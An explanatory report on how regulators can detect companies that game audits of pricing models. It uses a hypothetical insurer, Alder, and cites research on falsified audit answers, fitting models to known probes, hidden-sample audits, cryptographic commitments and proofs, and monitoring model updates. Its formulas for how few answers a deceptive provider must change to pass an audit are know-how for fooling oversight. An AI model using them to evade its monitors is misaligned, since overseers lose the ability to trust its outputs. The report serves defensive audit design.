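Verma and colleagues measured this with a simple linear classifier and a small neural network. After each examination, they looked for the most biased model of the same type that still gave the same answers on the tested cases. The possible increase in bias was consistently below the theoretical minimum for fully flexible models. After about 50 tests, the linear classifier's bias on the COMPAS reoffending data could increase very little. Choosing cases near the borderline between acceptance and refusal worked better than choosing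 at random, unlike in the worst case.

Godinot and colleagues compared linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and combinations of many trees like Alder's, using 500 settings in total. They tested 10% of the people in each of three datasets. Models that could fit random labels more easily left more room for a switch after the test. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted best on new data left almost no room for one.

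An honest insurer that only wants good predictions might therefore choose a model that is easy to audit. But a dishonest one may lose little accuracy by choosing a model that is harder to audit. In most of the comparisons, the settings that were hardest to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were single decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which had only 395 students.

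The bound also assumes that Alder knows which cases the regulator tested. Alder would know them if it answered the queries itself, but not if the regulator tested its own copy of the model with hidden probes.

The bound also assumes that the regulator never tests anyone new. If Alder raised the gap from 5 points to 80, a fresh random sample of 100 drivers from each group would almost certainly reveal it. The bound therefore applies only if the regulator examines the model once and afterwards, at most, repeats the same questions. Another assumption is that Alder wants the widest possible gap, even if that means refusing thousands of profitable customers. An insurer trying to make money would probably change fewer decisions, which would do less harm but also be harder to notice.

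### How likely is evasion in insurance?

An insurer would find it harder than Volkswagen did to hide what it does outside the test, because exhaust disperses while an insurance policy records the price and the customer has a copy. In states that require rate filings, examiners can compare that price with the filed one.

Examiners don't need a large sample to find widespread cheating. If Alder charged 5% of its customers something other than the approved price, a random sample of 60 policies would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Recognising the examiners wouldn't help Alder, because it would have charged those customers before anyone picked the sample.

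But examiners can't check a price from Alder's trees without a copy of the approved model. Even with a copy, they might dismiss deliberate overcharging as a few mistakes, because a 5% error rate is below the 10% benchmark for rating errors. A difference from the approved model also doesn't prove bad faith, because companies update their models for honest reasons too.

Policy records also leave out drivers whom Alder deters with very high quotes, so the regulator would need records of quotes and refusals too.

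Filing rules haven't always stopped insurers from charging more than the approved price. California's insurance commissioner fined Mercury Insurance $27.6 million in 2015 because its agents had added fees to approved premiums in about 184,000 transactions between 1999 and 2004. Mercury argued that the agents were independent brokers charging for their own services, but a state appeal court upheld the fine in 2019. Although the case didn't involve a learned model, it shows that a regulator can find and punish such charges, but the fine came more than ten years after customers had paid them.

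Whether a penalty deters evasion depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose Alder could gain $2 million by overcharging customers, and would have to refund it all and pay a fine if the regulator found out. With a 50% chance of discovery, any fine above $2 million would make the scheme unprofitable on average. With a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $18 million.

The Meta documents suggest that companies make such comparisons. According to Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the ads with the highest legal risk. One document described a decision to act only in response to impending regulation, though Meta denies that this is its policy. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. According to Interaksyon, Meta's staff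 calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

An established insurer could lose its licence for secretly charging customers something other than the approved price, so the risk is probably not worth taking. Fitting the model to known probes is more tempting. It creates no false records, because every customer pays exactly what the approved model calculates, and it may not break any rule. An insurer in Nova Scotia could try it with the Board's published driver profiles. But the Board also receives the pricing algorithm, so its actuaries might notice prices that drop only for those profiles.

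## How can a regulator make cheating harder?

A company that knows which cases the regulator will check can correct its answers on those cases and leave the rest unchanged. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh, Ferry and Gambs (2026) calculate how few answers it would have to change.

Suppose Alder offers cover to 86% of group A and 80% of group B, and the regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points. The regulator asks about 400 drivers, 200 from each group. Every refusal in group B that Alder changes to an acceptance raises that group's rate by half a point, so two false answers are enough to pass. In general, the company must change at least

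(gap − tolerance) × number of people in the smaller group

answers. If the sample contained only 40 people from group B, one false answer would do.

To catch such changes, the regulator can include check cases, whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because someone got a quote as an ordinary customer. The chance that at least one check case exposes the company is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

where n is the number of cases in the audit, m is the number of false answers, and k is the number of check cases. The remaining term, q, is the chance that the company can't tell a check case from the others. Even if Alder can never tell (q = 1), 20 check cases will catch two false answers in 400 only about 10% of the time. For a 95% chance, the regulator would need to know the true answers to about 310 of the 400 cases in advance.

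### Hiding the questions

The four researchers propose a way to stop the company from finding out which answers matter:

1. Alder and the regulator agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 drivers who resemble real applicants.
2. Alder runs all 2,000 through its model and stores the answers. It sends the regulator a short digest of them, which would expose any later change.
3. The regulator picks 400 of the drivers at random and reads their answers using private information retrieval, a technique that hides from Alder which answers it reads.
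4. The regulator calculates the gap from those 400 answers and compares the check cases with the answers it already knows.

In a simplified version of the retrieval, suppose the company has stored four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means an offer of cover. To read the third, the regulator sends an encrypted list of the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0. The company multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds up the results, which gives 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The encryption allows this arithmetic without revealing the numbers, so the company never learns which answer the regulator read. Only the regulator can decrypt the result.

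Alder now has to change answers without knowing which ones the regulator will read. With 1,000 drivers from each group in the candidate set, ten false answers would reduce the gap there from 6 points to 5. But a random sample of 400 would still show more than 5 points about half the time, so Alder needs a safety margin. The paper proves that a company will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

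(gap − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers. Here ε is the tolerance, and n_min and N_min are the sizes of the smaller group in the sample and in the candidate set. The paper presents this number as a minimum, but the proof shows only that it is enough, so a company might succeed with fewer changes.

For a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives Alder a margin of 21 points, more than the whole gap. The most Alder can do is remove the gap, which takes 60 false answers. Twenty perfectly disguised check cases would then catch Alder 46% of the time.

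The improvement comes from uncertainty about the sample, not from the size of the candidate set, because ten false answers in 2,000 are the same proportion as two in 400. A larger sample would measure the gap better but would also let a cheating company aim closer to the limit.

The researchers applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its gap and that the auditor had 50 check cases. Hiding the sample raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in the COMPAS reoffending data, and from 20% to 36% for gaps between men and women in credit card data. The chance stayed below 3% for a hate-speech dataset in which the smaller group made up 8% of cases. Detection roughly doubled in most comparisons because the calculation assumes that a company facing a hidden sample will remove its whole gap instead of half. A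 company willing to risk failing the audit would change fewer answers and be harder to catch.

Retrieval takes little time. Reading one answer took about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. These times exclude preparation.

A larger problem is that Alder could answer all 2,000 cases with a different model from the one it uses for customers. The digest would prevent Alder from changing those answers later, but wouldn't show which model produced them. Only the check cases could reveal the substitution, and to use them, the regulator needs to know what decisions real customers get.

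### Comparing audit answers with customers' answers

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that a regulator that sees only the company's audit answers can't detect a consistent set of false ones, however many questions it asks. The regulator needs a second source that the company doesn't control. The paper cites the 2024 European Parliament elections, when researchers found large differences between the data TikTok provided for research and what its public site showed.

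The two sources rarely match perfectly. A customer's screenshot of a quote may leave out the annual mileage, for example, so the regulator has to estimate it, and some honest quotes will look wrong. Suppose the matching is accurate a fraction p of the time and the company falsifies a fraction γ of its answers. The expected share of mismatches is

γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

If p is 94.2%, an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, while one that falsified 10% of its answers would produce about 19. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a method with this accuracy, which guessed gender from names, in an experiment on US census records. They detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries.

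The regulator has to estimate p from independent data. If Alder persuaded it that 15% of honest records fail to match, 19 mismatches in 127 would look normal.

A regulator can use mystery shopping to collect the answers customers receive, without the company's help. Citizens Advice, a British charity, used it to compare car insurance prices in eight English postcodes and found significant differences between areas. In a follow-up, it reported that crime, deprivation and population density didn't explain the price differences between ethnic groups. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, later analysed 6 million real policies, including their predicted and actual claims costs. It found that higher prices in areas with larger minority populations mostly reflected higher claims costs, according to *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates* (Croucher, 2025). Mystery shoppers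 couldn't have discovered this because they have no claims records.

Insurers also object that invented details can trigger their anti-fraud checks and change the quote, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. A regulator would have to rule out this explanation before accusing a company of cheating.

Quotes that real customers volunteer avoid the problem, although volunteers may not be typical. The regulator could instead take a random sample of 300 recent quotes from Alder's records and submit the same customer details to the audited model. If all 300 prices match, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of recorded quotes differ. Both prices must come from the same version of the model. The regulator should also check some of the records with the customers themselves, because Alder could falsify those too.

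### Keeping reference data private

A regulator can also look for false answers by checking how accurate a company's answers are. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that has past cases with known correct answers. If good models get 90% of these cases right, a score of 80% would be a reason for suspicion, because a company that changes answers just to close a gap will usually get more cases wrong.

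The regulator must keep the company from knowing which cases it has records for. Otherwise, the company can choose answers that close the gap between the groups and still agree with the records often enough. Even secret records don't help if they show no gap, because changing answers to close a gap would then make the answers agree more with the records.

In tests of the method on US employment data and photographs of celebrities, companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Using up to 5,000 test cases prevented this in only one of the four settings shown, in which the model had to tell whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Models rarely get this wrong, so altered answers stand out.

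Car insurance claims are much harder to predict. If 5% of Alder's customers claim each year, even an excellent model can't predict which ones will. Falsified prices could easily go unnoticed among its ordinary errors, so this method is probably better suited to decisions with a clear right answer.

### Fixing the model with cryptography

Godinot and colleagues showed that clever questions can't limit cheating by a company with a very flexible model. They conclude that regulators should get more than black-box access or explore audits based on certification. Cryptography allows a regulator to certify a model without seeing it.

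Alder would first run its model and a secret random number through a fixed calculation that produces a short fingerprint, called a commitment. The commitment reveals nothing about the model, but Alder can't feasibly find another model that matches it. If there is a dispute a year later, Alder can't pretend that the regulator approved a different model.

The commitment doesn't show that customers' prices come from the approved model. To prove that they do, Alder could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each price. This would prove, for example, that the committed model calculates a price of $1,040 for a particular driver, without revealing anything else about the model. To make the proof, Alder writes the steps of the calculation as equations and answers random challenges about them. If any equation is false, Alder will almost certainly fail a challenge.

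*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing it takes much longer, because the proof must cover every intermediate value in the calculation. Most recent measurements are for language models, which are far larger than pricing models. The table combines figures from that paper, *zkComposer* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model processes.

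| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 tokens | 148 seconds | *zkComposer* |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Unnamed model | 13 billion | One run on 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | One token | 0.019 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

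The hardware and security levels differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. GPT-2 took less than a tenth of a second to generate its 64 tokens, so the proof took about 1,600 times as long. The Gemma figure, from the vendor Attestable, is fast enough for a chatbot. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that supports a model with 671 billion parameters, and its proofs take no longer to check for larger models.

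Commercial use is still rare. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered these proofs, and judged that the method needed more research and development.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a company trained a tree model like Alder's correctly on a committed dataset. This would stop Alder from secretly editing the trees by hand. The proof for 100 trees took 19 to 93 minutes, and the two sides exchanged 52 to 154 gigabytes of data. Since the time grows in proportion to the number of trees, 300 similar trees would take roughly one to five hours. The system handles only yes-or-no predictions, so Alder would have to adapt it for prices.

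### Proving only a sample of answers

A company can save time by proving only some of its answers, as long as it can't predict which ones. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes such a system for yes-or-no decisions. When Alder accepts or refuses a driver, it signs the answer, and the driver's device sends the regulator a fingerprint of the question and answer. Later, Alder proves that the gap across all its recorded answers is within the limit. The regulator then picks a random sample from each group, and Alder has to prove that those answers match the fingerprints and came from the committed model.

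If Alder's cheating changes the measured gap by ε, and the regulator samples ν people from each group, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With a sample of 3,800 people from each group, Alder would have less than a 1% chance of hiding a change of even a quarter of a percentage point. The required sample size doesn't grow with the number of customers. In tests with a simple model on a laptop, each customer's answer took about 0.23 seconds and the final audit took about 83 minutes.

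The system relies on customers sending their fingerprints and on Alder being unable to create fake customers. It also requires data on each person's group, and insurers often don't record race.

For a model as small as Alder's, it would be simpler for the regulator to keep a copy of the approved model, take a random sample of customers and calculate their prices itself. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when a company refuses to hand over a copy, or when customers want to check their own prices.

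### When a proven model behaves badly

A proof that an answer came from the approved model doesn't show that the answer is fair or accurate. If the committed model overcharges 19-year-olds, Alder can produce a valid proof for every overcharge. It could also enter the wrong postcode for a customer and prove that it calculated the resulting price correctly.

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show that a company that knows some or all of the test cases before it commits to a model can prepare its training data so that the model does well on those cases and badly on others. In one experiment, such a model was more than 99% accurate in the audit but less than 30% accurate on new cases of the same kind. It passed the cryptographic checks because the company had trained it correctly and used the same model throughout.

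Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published certification systems were at least partly vulnerable. Comparing the statistics of the training and test data doesn't reliably expose the trick. They solve this by using test cases that are independent of both the model and its training data. Alder should therefore commit to its model before the regulator draws the test cases, and the regulator shouldn't reuse cases that Alder has seen. Nova Scotia's published driver profiles would fail this requirement.

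### Which defence stops which kind of cheating?

| Defence | What the company must do | What it makes harder | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden choice of cases | Answer a large candidate set and run the retrieval software | Changing only the answers the regulator will read | The company uses a different model for the whole set |
| Comparison with customers | Nothing for mystery shopping; provide records for sampled transactions | Giving examiners special answers | Everyone gets the same bad prices |
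| Private reference data | Answer the regulator's questions | Changing so many answers that accuracy suffers | False answers look like ordinary errors |
| Commitment | File a fingerprint of the model | Pretending later that the regulator approved another model | Customers' prices come from a different model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Run the proving software | Switching models for customers | The approved model is bad, or its inputs are false |
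| New cases after commitment | Fix the model before the test | Fitting the model to known cases | The sample misses a rare fault |

A regulator of car insurance should probably start by comparing the prices customers pay with the prices the approved model gives. This requires little new technology and helps prevent the most harmful kind of cheating, which is charging customers prices the regulator never saw. Testing with new cases takes little extra work and makes the company less tempted to fit its model to test cases it already knows. If the company won't provide a copy of its model, the regulator could consider using the hidden candidate set.

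### Penalties and records

Better detection lets a regulator deter cheating with smaller fines. Hiding the questions raised the chance of catching Alder from about 10% to 46%. For the $2 million scheme described earlier, that would cut the necessary fine from $18 million to about $2.4 million.

Regulators should penalize deception separately from unfair prices. An insurer may have a 6-point gap because of an honest mistake, but if it changes two answers to make the gap look like 5 points, it has lied. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make false statements in financial documents given to an insurance regulator, with a maximum sentence of ten years in most cases. The EU AI Act allows authorities to fine a large company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for answering their requests with misleading information.

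To prove deception, a regulator needs records of what the company did. Alder could log the time of each quote, the driver's details, the price or refusal, and the fingerprint of the model that produced it. To stop Alder from rewriting the log later, the regulator could require it to send a fingerprint of each day's entries by the following morning. Alder could still leave out a quote before sending the fingerprint, so the regulator would have to compare the log with quotes that customers had kept.

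The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. Six months would be too short for car insurance, because a driver who overpays in January may not compare prices until the policy comes up for renewal a year later.

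## Does an approval still hold after the model is updated?

A regulator approves one version of Alder's model at one moment. Alder will want to update the model as new claims come in, and its customers will change even if the model doesn't. How much the regulator has to check again depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Example at Alder | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Alder fits new trees to the latest claims | Any price may change |
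| Recalibration | Alder raises every price by 4% because repairs cost more | Every price changes, but a driver who paid twice as much as another still does |
| New input data | The company that sells Alder a neighbourhood risk score revises the score | Prices change although the trees don't |
| Software migration | Alder moves the same trees to a new computer system | No price should change |
| Population drift | Thieves start to target a particular hatchback | No price changes, but some no longer match costs |

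The regulator would therefore learn very little from a notice that Alder had "updated its model". *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) makes this point about medical devices in the EU and recommends recording how a model changed, why, and with what data.

Software migration should be the safest of these changes, but it's easy to make small mistakes. Suppose one of Alder's trees checks whether someone drives more than 12,000 miles a year, and a programmer rewrites the condition as "12,000 miles or more". The mistake affects only drivers who report exactly 12,000 miles, but people often report round numbers. Say it changes the price for 1,000 of Alder's 200,000 drivers, or 0.5%.

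### Repeating the old tests

If none of the regulator's original 400 probes has a mileage of exactly 12,000, all 400 will pass again, however often the regulator repeats them. New random probes can find the mistake, but each has a 99.5% chance of missing it, so the chance that 200 of them all miss it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 600 probes, that chance falls to 5%, which matches the rule of three.

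Even a probe that covers an affected driver may pass. If the driver's price rises from $1,040 to $1,110, it is still within the approved range of $900 to $1,200. The regulator would have to compare the new price with the old one to notice the change.

A regulator with copies of both versions can run them on Alder's whole customer file instead of a sample and list every price that changed. This takes 40 seconds at 10,000 prices a second. All 1,000 drivers on the list would have reported 12,000 miles, which would show the regulator where the mistake is. Nobody has to set an approved range for this test. It covers only the drivers in the file, though, so the regulator should add some invented drivers with rare combinations of inputs.

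Retraining is harder to check because it may change nearly every price by a few dollars. The regulator then has to decide which changes are large enough to matter and whether they are improvements.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce this work for yes-or-no decisions. If two models make the same decision about a driver, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ only because of drivers on whom they disagree. If the old and new models disagree about 0.5% of drivers, the new model's error rate can be at most 0.5 percentage points higher. A regulator willing to accept that increase doesn't need to know the right decision for any driver. Otherwise, experts can check a sample of the drivers on whom the models disagree.

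Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It cleared 56% of harmless updates without any expert judgement. When an update did need experts, they had to judge a median of 327 cases, compared with 2,906 when the cases came from all the data. The extra errors could still fall mostly on one group, but the method can test groups separately if the regulator chooses them in advance.

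### Trying until the model passes

If Alder resubmits a model that failed, the regulator needs fresh probes, because Alder may have corrected only the prices that failed. But fresh probes aren't enough if Alder keeps resubmitting. A model that misprices 1% of customers has a 5% chance of passing 300 random probes. If Alder submits 20 such models, each mispricing different customers, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The regulator could require more probes when a company tries repeatedly. With 600 probes per attempt, the chance that any of the 20 models passes is about 5%.

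Developers can fool themselves in the same way, because they often try many possible updates and keep the one that scores best on their test data, and part of that score is luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often such an update was no better than the current model on separate data. Across five collections of datasets, this was true of 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that developers would have accepted for their higher test scores. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% were no better. Choosing each update on one part of the data, judging it on another and requiring a clear gain reduced the overall share to at most 1.7%.

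Small losses can also add up. If the regulator lets each quarterly update increase Alder's error rate by up to half a percentage point, the rate could rise by six points in three years, even though every update passes. The regulator should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally approved.

### Four ways to regulate updates

| Regulator | What triggers a review | Who decides | Evidence | What can slip through |
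|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, for hurricane models | A new version or platform, or any other difference from the accepted model | The Commission's chair with specialists if results are the same; usually the whole Commission if they differ | Signed certification, with detailed results on request | Errors that don't affect the standard results |
| Gaming regulators | Any change to the approved software | The regulator, often relying on a test laboratory | A matching digital fingerprint | Faults in the approved version |
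| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A significant change outside an approved plan | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer applies it | Tests described in the plan | Harms that those tests don't measure |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Usually the company at first | A new conformity assessment | Changes the company wrongly considers minor |

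### Same results, new software

Florida's acceptance of a hurricane model also lists the software platforms that run it. If a company changes only the platform, it can ask the Commission to treat the new one as functionally equivalent, meaning that the model still produces the same loss estimates.

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) describes the current procedure. A senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist sign a form for the company certifying that they have tested the update, that it has no effect on the Florida model, and that the main loss tables match those of the accepted version. The company sends the tables only if the Commission's chair asks for them. It can use the new platform for up to 60 days while it waits for an answer.

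Moody's went through this process twice in the summer of 2025, under the previous edition of the standards. It wrote on 20 June about version 2.44.0 of its Risk Modeler platform and on 29 July about version 2.45.0, and received a reply within six days each time. Martin (2025), a structural engineer and then the Commission's acting chair, explained in the replies that the review covered Moody's letter and certification form, with input from two members of the Professional Team, and concluded that each update "appears functionally equivalent" to the accepted model.

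This was a light review, but the risk was probably low because the hurricane model kept the same build number and only the software that runs it changed. Both letters also compare the new platform with the ones the Commission originally accepted, so the second update couldn't build on a small error in the first. Neither letter extends the approval, which still expires on 1 November 2027. By then, Moody's will need to have passed a full review under newer standards.

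The company supplies the evidence, which is a weakness. The loss tables also describe standard houses, so they might not reveal a migration error that affects only an unusual type of roof.

The Commission is much stricter if a company finds that customers have been using a model that differs from the accepted one. If no loss estimate changes, the company only has to document the difference. If loss costs change by no more than 1% in any zip code, it has 14 days to correct the model, and the Commission reviews the correction at a meeting. Larger changes lead to immediate suspension, and the company loses its approval if it doesn't fix the model within 60 days. (Estimates of rare, very large losses have their own limits.)

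### Exactly the same software

Gaming regulators often use a stricter test for slot machines. A laboratory examines the software and records a fingerprint of the whole file. Inspectors can later compare it with the fingerprint of the software in a casino's machine, and the two will differ if even a single character has changed.

This would catch Alder's mistake about 12,000 miles without any probes. But correcting a spelling mistake in a programmer's note could also change the fingerprint, so the regulator would have to review harmless changes or let a laboratory clear them. A fingerprint of the trees also wouldn't change if the neighbourhood risk score changed, so Alder's regulator would need fingerprints of the input tables too.

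A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved software was sound. In 2017 Eddie Tipton, a former security director for a group of US state lotteries, admitted rigging draws with code that made a random number generator predictable on three dates a year. Tests on other dates would have looked normal. A fingerprint check would have exposed the code if Tipton added it after certification, but not if the certified version already contained it.

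### Approving changes in advance

Medical software can improve as it learns from new patients, but a full review of every improvement would be slow. The FDA therefore lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its device (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Other countries may follow, since an international forum of device regulators has published principles for such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

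A similar plan might let Alder retrain its model every January on the latest five years of claims. Alder could use the new version only if it predicted claims at least as well as the old one, never lowered a price because of an accident, and kept the average gap between groups A and B below $50. Otherwise, Alder would keep the old version. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a similar recommendation in the FDA's guidance, that a manufacturer record a failed update and not use it.

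Under such a plan, the approval covers a way of making models rather than a single model. Training often involves random choices, so Alder could retrain twice on the same claims and get different prices. A good result for this year's model doesn't guarantee one for next year's, so Alder would need to run the tests each time it retrains.

The tests also need data that the developers haven't used. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance calls for "sequestered" test data, which the manufacturer keeps separate from development. The manufacturer still runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The paper suggests that modified devices could go through benchmark tests again.

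### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a company must repeat the conformity assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. If a system continues to learn after launch, changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

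A life insurer could therefore describe its annual retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each year. It would need a new assessment if it replaced its tree-based model with a neural network it had never mentioned and the network was less accurate than the insurer had declared. It would also need one if it started using the pricing model to decide who gets a medical examination and that wasn't part of the original purpose. A company that makes a substantial modification to someone else's system takes over the provider's legal duties.

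The insurer initially judges whether a change is substantial. Since it usually also carries out the assessment, an outsider might never look at the change. Population drift doesn't count as a modification, because the system hasn't changed. The Act relies on companies to monitor their systems for such problems after launch.

### Do updates stay within the plan?

Both the FDA and the EU let companies describe future changes in advance, but this is useful only if updates change what the company said they would. Usama and Qadir (2026) tested this in *Where Did the Update Go?* with language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained models to improve in one subject, such as medicine, or to follow a new policy, then checked whether the models' answers to other multiple-choice questions changed.

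When models were updated with a common method that trains a small set of extra parameters, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the area the update was meant to change. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers to non-medical questions, but a regulator who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this, because accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points.

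Usama and Qadir propose that a company declare the area it intends to change and publish a fingerprint of that declaration before training. Anyone with both versions of the model can then run them on cases outside the area and count how often their answers differ, without knowing the right answers. The company can reduce these differences by also training the new model to match the old one's answers to other questions. For many updates, this cut unintended changes to between a third and a seventh of their previous level. A few hundred to a few thousand test questions were then enough to certify that at most 5% of answers outside the area had changed.

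The method doesn't work for open-ended chat. When the researchers processed the same prompts in different batches, tiny rounding differences caused even an unchanged model to give substantially different replies to 11% to 21% of them.

Alder could limit a change more easily. To change only the prices of electric vans, it could keep its 300 trees as they are and add one that first tests whether the vehicle is an electric van. The new tree would add nothing for any other vehicle, and an inspector could confirm this by reading that one test.

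A regulator might care more about the gap in average price between groups than about individual prices. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies which updates preserve properties like this gap. If the regulator checked only the gap, Alder could change thousands of prices as long as the gap stayed the same. That check would be enough for a rule about group averages, but not for one about individual drivers.

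### How insurers file a refreshed model

US insurers call a retrained version of a filed model a refresh. If a refresh changes the rates, the insurer has to file the new rates under the state's usual rules. In a file-and-use state, Alder could therefore charge the new rates before anyone had reviewed them.

The NAIC's white paper suggests asking why the new model is better than the old one and which inputs the insurer has dropped. It also mentions double lift charts, which compare two models' predictions with actual claims. Alder could look at the tenth of past customers whose predicted claims increase most under the new model. If the old model predicts average claims of $600 for this group, the new one predicts $720 and the actual average is $710, the new model is much closer.

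Reviewers still lack a standard list of what to request for a refresh. In its June 2025 draft manual, the NAIC planned to modify its checklist for refreshes but hadn't yet done so. Its staff also write reports comparing an insurer's model in one state with the version they reviewed in another, but now only if they have time within 30 days of the request.

An insurer can also fail to file changes that nobody thinks of as changes to rates. Alder's programmers might see no reason to tell the regulator about a new computer system, and Alder might not know that its supplier had revised a risk score. Market conduct examiners might find the resulting errors later.

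### Checking continuously

A regulator could check policies every week instead of waiting for an examination, but ordinary statistical tests give too many false alarms when they are repeated. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows this with 10,000 simulated series of 200 fair coin tosses. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so in 16.5% of the series when it was run at five points in each series.

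Sequential tests avoid this problem. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that everything is fine. Suppose Alder's regulator picks recent policies at random and recalculates each price with the approved model. It will tolerate a difference in 1% of policies but wants to know if the rate is closer to 3%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each policy:

- if the price matches, multiply the score by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98;
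- if the price differs, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3.

If 1% of prices differ, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the regulator checks it. With four wrong prices among the first 60 policies, the score is 3⁴ × 0.98⁵⁶, or about 26, so the regulator can investigate immediately. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that such tests keep their error rate even when the auditor chooses new cases in response to earlier results. In the coin-toss simulation, a sequential test raised a false alarm only 3.1% of the time.

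The score can become slow to reflect new mistakes, though. After 1,000 correct prices it would be less than one 500-millionth, and Alder would have to make many mistakes before the score recovered. The regulator can deal with this by starting a new score every month, but it then has to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

### When the customers change

Sequential tests can also help Alder decide how to respond to population drift. If repair costs rise by 20% for every car, Alder can raise all its prices and keep the same trees. If past accidents no longer predict new ones, it needs to retrain.

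Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates these problems for models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. Xu uses the formula

log-odds of early repayment = α + β × (model's predicted log-odds)

where log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A change in α moves everyone's risk up or down, as when interest rates fall and more people refinance. A lower β means that high-risk and low-risk loans differ less than before. To test β alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and looks only at which loans they were. If 300 of 20,000 homeowners repay early, α affects the number 300 but not which 300 they are.

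Xu followed a model retrained every January and another left unchanged from 2015. For both, the test of the overall level raised an alarm in January 2018, two years after monitoring began. The test for a β below the acceptable minimum raised no alarm for either model by August 2025. A separate rule for detecting any change in β signaled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018, but this rule protects less well against false alarms. A lender with these results would probably start by adjusting the overall level, and couldn't assume that retraining every year had kept the predictions accurate.

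### Detecting a silent change

Researchers have developed cheap ways to find out whether a company has changed a model that outsiders can only query. Most of this work is on language models, which many businesses use through an online service.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes by repeatedly sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it gives to possible next words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so a statistical test compares their averages over time. The method scored 0.915 on deliberately altered models, where guessing would score 0.5. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an older method that scored 0.670 and $332 for another that scored 0.878. The researchers also monitored 189 real services for over four months and found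 36 likely changes at six of the providers.

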